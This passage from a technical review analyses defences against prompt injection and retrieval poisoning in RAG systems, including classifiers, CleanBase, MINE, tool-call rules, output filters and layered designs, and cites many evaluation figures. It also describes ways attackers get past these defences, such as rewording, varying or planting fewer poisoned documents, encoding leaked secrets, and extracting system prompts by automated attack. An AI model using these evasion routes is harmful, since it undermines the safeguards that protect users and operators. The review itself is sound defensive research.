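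DataSentinel missed at least 23.4% of He and colleagues' fixed attacks on Qwen3-4B, since that share succeeded with the detector in place. Changing the test collection was enough to expose this weakness. The original result was specific to its test collection and to the attackers DataSentinel's developers tried. The encouraging adaptive tests of PIShield, IntentGuard and RETA were also run by the researchers who designed those defences, and independent tests could lower their results too.

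Nasr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attackers can get past every detector tested, even when detectors are combined, but that detectors are still useful for blocking unsophisticated and opportunistic attacks.

### How far a stronger model helps

Text that passes the classifier must still get the language model to follow it. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) measured this step alone by testing Gemini models with safety classifiers and other external defences switched off. In each of 100 simulated scenarios, the attacker tried to trigger a tool call unrelated to the user's task. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, attacked by a group of agents running the same model, resisted in 87 scenarios when the attacker had 150 queries, and in 66 at the largest budget of up to 320 queries.

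If the attacker had kept succeeding at the rate of the first 150 queries, the model would have resisted in about 74 scenarios after 320 queries. It resisted in fewer, as one would expect if the attacker learned from failed attempts, although 100 scenarios are too few to establish this. The attacker's ability also mattered. Gemini 4 Argon resisted in every scenario when weaker Gemini models attacked it with 150 queries. Three open models, including Kimi K3, resisted the strongest attacker in at most five scenarios after 150 queries.

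These results concern models, so they do not show how often a classifier in front of Gemini 4 Argon would have caught the planted text. They may also overstate the risk of serious harm. Most of the requested actions were harmless, such as recording a blood-pressure reading, and a model may be more likely to refuse a plainly dangerous one.

A short test can miss failures that appear only after many attempts. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), the strongest defences that relied on a model failed only after 247 to 277 rounds, whereas an output filter leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

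### Evading the classifier without losing the effect

To cause harm, an adaptive attacker's altered text must get past the classifier and still make the language model act on it. These aims can conflict, as Zou and colleagues suggested after their adaptive test of PIShield. Evasion rates measure only the first aim, since Shire and Kim count an attack as successful once the classifier passes it, which is appropriate for measuring the classifier alone.

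The email contest gives some evidence of this conflict. In its first phase, detectors let through about half of all submissions, but only about 3,000 (12%) of the roughly 24,000 that made the assistant send exactly the right message. Abdelnabi and colleagues see this as a trade-off between avoiding detection and achieving the attacker's goal. Part of the difference may also arise because the submissions that passed probably included probes and unfinished attempts, which would look harmless and do nothing. Even so, fewer than 1% of all submissions passed every stage.

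*RedVisor* (2026) draws the same conclusion from a test on a model that looks for injections before it answers. When attack text was tuned to make the model report no injection, one measure of how well the model located attacks fell from 0.94 to 0.82, but attack success rose only from 3% to 5%. *RedVisor* suggests that the changes needed for evasion weakened the attacks. Another possible reason is that the model still located most of them.

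Defenders can't depend on the conflict between evading the classifier and influencing the model, because attacks that the classifier misses can still work. Biswas ran 210 fixed attacks from BIPIA on two small Qwen models. On the larger model, the attacks that Prompt Guard 2 missed succeeded 44% of the time, compared with 37% for those it caught. For the second version of Protect AI's detector, the rates were 38% for missed attacks and 46% for caught ones. Both differences were small enough to be due to chance. Biswas then had a program reword attacks without access to the detectors' internals. The miss rates rose to nearly 100%, and some of the reworded attacks still worked on the models.

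## What other safeguards add to a classifier

An intent classifier can fail when it has too much text to check, when a malicious passage looks ordinary, or when an attacker has tuned the text to evade it. Safeguards that don't rely on a passage's wording can help in some of these cases.

### Control over who can write to the store

Limiting who can add text to a store reduces the amount of text the operator has to screen. In the earlier example of a million passages, 100 of them malicious, screening the whole store produced about 82 real alarms and 9,999 false ones. Suppose a small team of editors wrote 900,000 of those passages, and the other 100,000, including all the malicious ones, came from incoming email and a public form. Screening only the email and form entries with the same classifier still produces about 82 real alarms but only 999 false ones. The share of alarms that are real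 rises from under 1% to 7.6%.

To treat passages differently by source, the system has to record who wrote each one and how it arrived. A digital signature can provide further evidence that a document came from a known source and that nobody has changed it since. Neither measure shows that the content is harmless, because an editor may paste in a paragraph from a hostile web page, or an attacker may take over an editor's account. Giving editors' text a higher threshold is therefore safer than exempting it from the classifier. Some stores, such as the mailboxes used in the EchoLeak attack, also have to stay open to outsiders.

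Limiting write access also makes later defences more effective. Apurba, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection*, tested a RAG system that detects attacks on a computer network. A language model labels new traffic using retrieved records of similar past traffic, which already have labels such as "benign". The simulated attacker planted records of real attacks labelled "benign", and the defence moved suspicious records down the search ranking. The defended system scored 1.0, meaning it performed as well as on a clean store, when the attacker could poison 1% of the records, but only 0.57 when the attacker could poison 30%. They note that signatures and human review would normally keep an attacker well below 30%.

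Even after full recovery, the RAG system was not a good detector. On the same balanced set of queries, the clean system had a macro-F1 of 0.27, while XGBoost, a conventional machine-learning method, scored 0.68.

### Finding groups of planted documents

An attacker who wants to control the answer to a question often plants several documents about it to fill most of the search results. A classifier that reads one passage at a time cannot detect this pattern. *CleanBase* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searches the whole store for such groups of documents before anyone uses it.

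CleanBase first converts each document into a vector and links it to the 10 documents most similar to it. It then discards the weaker links. From a random half of the links, it computes the mean similarity μ and the standard deviation σ, and keeps only links with a similarity above

τ = μ + 2.5σ

If the mean is 0.70 and the standard deviation is 0.06, the threshold is 0.85. Finally, CleanBase flags every document that belongs to a clique, a group of at least three documents that are all linked to one another. When it did not discard weak links, CleanBase flagged 99.5% of the harmless documents in a collection of 2.7 million.

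Jin and colleagues compared CleanBase with the first Prompt Guard and DataSentinel on six collections. The table gives the average share of planted documents that each detector missed, with the false-alarm rates in the last row:

| Attack | Prompt Guard 1 | DataSentinel | CleanBase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction to give a certain answer | 0.0% | 69.8% | 0.0% |
| PoisonedRAG, without access to the search system | 35.6% | 98.4% | 5.7% |
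| PoisonedRAG, with full access to the search system | 44.8% | 97.2% | 34.2% |
| False alarms | 27.9% | 0.4% | 1.9% |

The PoisonedRAG results are the most useful for an operator who already has a classifier, because nokast-secureRAG missed nearly all PoisonedRAG passages. CleanBase caught 94.3% of the documents from the version of the attack that has no access to the search system. It detects that several documents are unusually alike, but it cannot tell that their facts are false.

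Removing the flagged documents cut that attack's success rate from 97% to 6% on HotpotQA, a collection based on Wikipedia. Across all nine attacks and six collections, the average fell from about 70% to 9%. Some of the remaining 9% may not be due to the attacks. CleanBase removed every document that contained a plain instruction, yet the AI judge counted 6.3% of the answers as successes. The language model may have produced the attacker's answer by itself, or the judge may have made mistakes.

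Even a false-alarm rate of 1.9% produces many false alarms in a large store. In the collection of 2.7 million, CleanBase flagged about 48,000 harmless documents and 452 of the 500 planted using PoisonedRAG, so fewer than 1% of the documents it flagged were planted. Jin and colleagues argue that removing harmless documents does little damage when others contain the same information. In their tests, the share of questions for which the search found a relevant document fell only from 66.0% to 65.7%.

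That argument may not hold for a company's store, which can contain successive versions of a travel policy or monthly reports based on one template. CleanBase could flag and remove every version. Quarantining each group would be safer than deleting it, and a reviewer could assess the whole group at once. CleanBase's detection rate also depends heavily on the embedding model. In the largest test of embedding models, it missed 92.6% of the PoisonedRAG documents with ANCE, compared with 9.6% with the default model.

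An attacker who plants only one or two documents always escapes CleanBase, because a clique needs at least three. On a collection of financial questions, planting two documents instead of five lowered PoisonedRAG's success rate from 42% to 29% without any defence, and CleanBase did not lower it further. A more forceful text may lose less of its effect when planted alone, since Chang, Bao and colleagues succeeded with most models using a single tuned text per question.

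An attacker can also plant five documents and make them less alike. When a language model reworded them for variety, CleanBase missed 20.3% of them, and the attack succeeded 20.0% of the time, compared with 46.8% without a defence. When the attacker had full knowledge of CleanBase and the search system, CleanBase missed 96.1% of the documents, and the attack succeeded 37.3% of the time, almost the same as the 38.7% without a defence.

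CleanBase and an intent classifier may still work well together. A single planted document has to influence the model on its own, so it may need a more explicit instruction, which a classifier is more likely to catch. This is a conjecture. Jin and colleagues combined CleanBase with Meta-SecAlign, the language model trained to resist injection, and the average attack success rate fell from 9.1% to 8.0%.

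CleanBase took one minute to check 57,638 documents, compared with 13 minutes for Prompt Guard and over 10 hours for DataSentinel. An operator has to repeat the check as the store grows, because a new document can form a group with two old ones.

### Keeping only the relevant text

Another approach keeps the text that best fits the question and discards the rest, without deciding whether any of it is malicious. *MINE* (Phan, Pham and Nguyen, 2026) applies this to retrieved text before it reaches the language model. It divides the text into spans of one or more sentences, converts each span into a vector, and looks for a set of spans that scores well on two measures.

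The first measure is relevance to the question. If the average vector of a set has a cosine similarity of c to the question, its relevance is

MI = −½ ln(1 − c²)

Mutual information (MI) measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The formula relies on a simplifying assumption about how the vectors are distributed, and in practice it only rescales similarity so that the result grows faster near the top of the scale. A similarity of 0.5 gives 0.14, and 0.8 gives 0.51.

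The second measure is spread, the average squared distance between the vectors in the set and their centre. MINE looks for the set with the highest value of

MI − 0.4 × spread

Even 20 spans give more than a million possible sets, so instead of trying them all, MINE starts with the same weight on every span, adjusts the weights in 20 small steps to increase the combined score, and keeps the spans with the highest weights. It keeps five spans for short texts and 40 for long ones, and puts the most relevant first.

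Suppose a user asks about train fares and one retrieved passage contains an order to write a shoe advertisement. The order is unrelated to the question and its vector is far from those of the other spans, so it scores badly on both relevance and spread. In a test of MINE with a small Llama model, using spread as well as relevance cut the success rate of planted instructions from 12.0% to 0.5% and raised the share of correct answers from 79.5% to 84.3%.

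The next table shows average results for Llama-3.1-70B with five kinds of attack. The long texts average about 4,000 words:

| Defence | Correct answers, short texts | Attack success, short texts | Correct answers, long texts | Attack success, long texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.4% | 70.5% | 29.9% | 75.5% |
| User's question repeated after the text | 68.2% | 29.4% | 69.9% | 25.5% |
| INDIRECT-PIA, a trained detector | 69.0% | 0.0% | 72.1% | 0.0% |
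| MINE | 91.9% | 0.6% | 89.3% | 0.4% |

INDIRECT-PIA finds and removes injected instructions. It stopped every attack, but the model often failed to answer the question correctly afterwards. When an attack moved gradually from the subject of the text to a new task, the model answered only 4.0% of the questions about short texts correctly, compared with 92.2% with MINE. The detector had probably removed the evidence along with the attack. An attacker can therefore make a system useless even when the attack success rate is zero. On text without attacks, MINE reduced the share of correct answers only from 92.5% to 92.2%.

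The main tests favour MINE because the planted instructions have little to do with the question. An entry like the one in NVIDIA's bookshelf example is on topic and could score as highly relevant. Phan and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew all of MINE's settings and planted two on-topic spans at opposite ends of each text. These attacks succeeded 4.8% of the time in short texts and 23.2% in long ones, where the share of correct answers fell to 65.1%. MINE is not designed to stop false facts, which attackers deliberately write about the question's subject.

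The questions were also favourable, because Phan and colleagues built the long texts so that a single span could answer each one. If a question needs evidence from two unrelated pages, MINE could lose one of them because it penalises spread. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that tables, code and other text without ordinary sentences can also cause problems, because a span may then combine an attack with legitimate content.

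### Limits on actions and checks on output

If a malicious passage gets past every filter, the harm depends on what the language model can do. An assistant that only answers questions about expenses does not need an email tool, and without one it cannot carry out a planted instruction to forward messages. If an assistant does need email, the application can block messages to outside addresses or require the user to confirm each message.

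Rules that restrict a model's tool calls work however an attacker words the injected passage, because the program enforcing them does not interpret the text. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) describes several recent systems of this kind, including ClawGuard, which checks each tool call against rules that the user has confirmed. Such systems limit what a compromised model can do, whereas a classifier is meant to prevent the compromise. They do not stop an injected passage from causing a wrong answer, because the model can give one without calling a tool.

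The application can also check the model's response before anyone receives it. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* compares this check with other defences. The researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a system prompt that contained three secrets, including an authentication token. A second copy of the model tried to extract them through chat, sending 10 messages per round and revising the most successful ones. The experiments included more than 20,000 attacks across nine configurations, which ranged from no defence to all defences combined.

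The screen on incoming messages combined fixed patterns with another Gemini model as a classifier. It had a critical leak in round 39, sooner than any other single defence in the extended test. Security rules in the prompt failed in round 49, and markers around the user's text failed in round 84. The difference between 39 and 49 rounds means little, since the paper reports only one extended run for each defence.

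The output filter was ordinary application code that blocked any response containing text from the system prompt. Nothing leaked when the filter was used, either alone or with the other defences. The paper gives the number of attacks in these tests as 15,000, but it also describes six runs of 5,000 attacks each, which would make 30,000.

The test made a perfect result likely. The scoring program counted a leak only if the response contained an exact secret, the assistant's name or at least seven consecutive words from the system prompt. The filter also looked for exact matches with that prompt, so a secret written in Base64 or spelled out letter by letter could pass the filter without counting as a leak. The researchers acknowledge this weakness of exact matching and propose adding a check for meaning. Most of them work for Swept AI, which sells security testing for AI systems.

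They then removed the output filter from the combined defence. Of 5,000 attacks, 23 leaked something, but none scored more than 0.1, where each complete secret was worth 0.3. The remaining defences therefore leaked fragments of instructions but no whole secret, although each model-based defence had failed badly within 300 rounds when used alone. This is better evidence for combining defences than the filter's perfect score.

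An output filter is useful for blocking information that the operator can list in advance, such as passwords and access keys. In a RAG system, it could also block links to unapproved websites, which an attacker might use to send data out. It cannot protect a confidential document that the model summarises in new words, and a list of forbidden strings would not catch a false answer such as the wrong canteen hours.

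### What each layer contributes

The best way to measure what a safeguard adds is to remove it and leave the others in place. In *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots*, Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) did this with a customer-support chatbot that had three layers of defence. The first screened the user's message with fixed patterns and a small trained classifier. The second labelled each part of the prompt by source, told the model which sources took priority, and scanned retrieved passages for known attack phrases. The third checked the model's response for leaked instructions, harmful content and departures from the chatbot's expected role.

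The average attack success rates for GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Mistral 7B were:

| Configuration | Attack success |
|---|---|
| No defence | 71.4% |
| All three layers | 11.3% |
| Without message screening | 22.4% |
| Without source labels and passage scanning | 26.7% |
| Without response checks | 31.5% |
| Message screening only | 44.2% |
| Source labels and passage scanning only | 51.8% |
| Response checks only | 38.6% |

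Removing the response checks weakened the defence most. Ahmed and colleagues report that the layers separately reduce attack success by 27.2, 19.6 and 32.8 percentage points, a total of 79.6, but together reduce it by 60.1. These figures contradict their claim that the layers achieve more together than the sum of their separate effects.

A sum is a poor yardstick anyway, because no defence can remove more than 71.4 points. A fairer comparison assumes that each layer stops the same proportion of attacks whether or not the others are present. The expected success rate is then

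71.4% × (44.2 / 71.4) × (51.8 / 71.4) × (38.6 / 71.4) ≈ 17.3%

The measured rate of 11.3% is lower, so the layers seem to complement one another. This makes sense because message screening can stop only direct attacks, while passage scanning targets stored ones. The difference is about 17 of the 284 test attacks, which is suggestive but not conclusive.

The trained classifier never received retrieved text, so the study doesn't measure what running an intent classifier on retrieved passages would add. About a third of the test attacks arrived in documents. Of the 32 attacks that succeeded against the full system, eight were implicit instructions in retrieved text that contained none of the phrases the scan searches for.

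The false-alarm figures are also doubtful. Ahmed and colleagues report a rate of 4.8% for the full system and 5.1% for message screening alone. Adding layers cannot unblock a harmless message that the first layer has blocked, so the full system's rate should be at least 5.1% unless the thresholds changed.

*Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Ramakrishnan and Balaji, 2025) tests a filter that screens retrieved passages. The filter compares each passage's vector with those of harmless passages and known attacks, and looks for suspicious phrases. On 847 test cases with seven models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, attacks succeeded 73.2% of the time without a defence and 41.0% with the filter. Adding clearer boundaries and warnings to the prompt reduced the rate to 23.4%, and also checking the response reduced it to 8.7%.

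The filter seems to contribute most, cutting the attack success rate by 32.2 percentage points, but it was added first, when the most attacks were still succeeding. It prevented 44% of the attacks that would have succeeded. The prompt changes prevented 43% of those remaining, and the response check prevented 63% of those that still got through. The study added the layers in a fixed order, so it did not measure how much worse the full system would be without the filter. The filter cut the success rate of simple attacks by 78% but that of the most sophisticated attacks by only 42%, and none of the attackers adapted to the defence.

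The full system wrongly flagged 5.7% of harmless passages, compared with 8.2% for the filter alone. Ramakrishnan and Balaji explain that checking the response can correct an overly aggressive filter. Performance on ordinary tasks fell to 94.3% of its original level.

In the network study by Apurba and colleagues, most of the protection came from a check specific to the application. It compares each record's vector with the average vector for every type of traffic. If a record labelled "benign" is closest to the average for a type of attack, the check lowers its search ranking. An attacker can't easily avoid this, because a planted record has to resemble attack traffic to be retrieved at the right moment.

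Moving suspicious records down the ranking worked better than removing them. Retrieving several records instead of one also helped, reducing the share of cases in which planted instructions changed the label from between 35% and 55% to between 0.6% and 2.4%. The extra records may help less with questions about facts that appear on only one page, because no other page contradicts the planted text.

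### When two filters are better than one

If two filters each miss 10% of attacks and their errors are independent, they both miss only 1%. If their errors are correlated, the share that both miss is

m² + ρm(1 − m)

where m is each filter's miss rate and ρ is the correlation between their misses. With m at 10% and a correlation of 0.5, both filters miss 5.5% of attacks. With a correlation of 1, the second filter adds nothing.

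Two filters that work separately can still make correlated errors, because some attacks are harder for both. Suppose 14% of attacks are subtle, and each filter misses 60% of those but only 2% of the others. Each filter misses about 10% of all attacks. Even if their errors are independent within each group, about 5% of attacks get past both filters, and nearly all of those are subtle.

Intent classifiers are likely to miss many of the same attacks because developers train them on similar examples. Munirathinam observes that the widely used open-source detectors he examined rely on some combination of fixed patterns, fine-tuned classifiers and comparison with stored attacks. On three public benchmarks, the pattern-based part of his tool, prompt-shield, caught about 92% of explicit attempts to override instructions, but only 35% to 45% of subtle indirect ones. Adding a classifier such as Prompt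 Guard 2, which also looks for explicit overrides, would probably do little to catch the subtle attacks.

Filters that use different signals are more promising. One prompt-shield detector looks for sudden changes in writing style. When Munirathinam made attacks too short for it to analyse, its detection rate fell from 100% to 0%. The full set of detectors still caught all 20 attacks, but caught only 14 without the trained classifier. This is a small test by the tool's developer, and the attacks were adapted to only one detector. Nasr and colleagues found that attackers who adapt to a whole combination of filters can get past it.

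Adding filters also adds false alarms if the system blocks any passage that a filter flags. Two independent filters that each have a 1% false-alarm rate would together flag about 2% of harmless passages. On 50 business documents not used to design the detectors, prompt-shield without its trained classifier caught 22 of 30 attacks but flagged two of the 20 harmless documents.

The operator can instead require both filters to flag a passage. If each catches 90% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless passages, and their errors are independent, together they catch 81% of attacks and flag 0.01% of harmless passages. In a store with 100 malicious passages in a million, nearly half of the flagged passages would be malicious.

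That result depends on the two filters' false alarms being independent, which an operator can check without any attack text. If each filter flags 100 of 10,000 harmless passages and the errors are independent, about one passage should be flagged by both. If both filters flag the same 50 passages, the combined false-alarm rate is 0.5%, and requiring agreement has only halved the number of false alarms.
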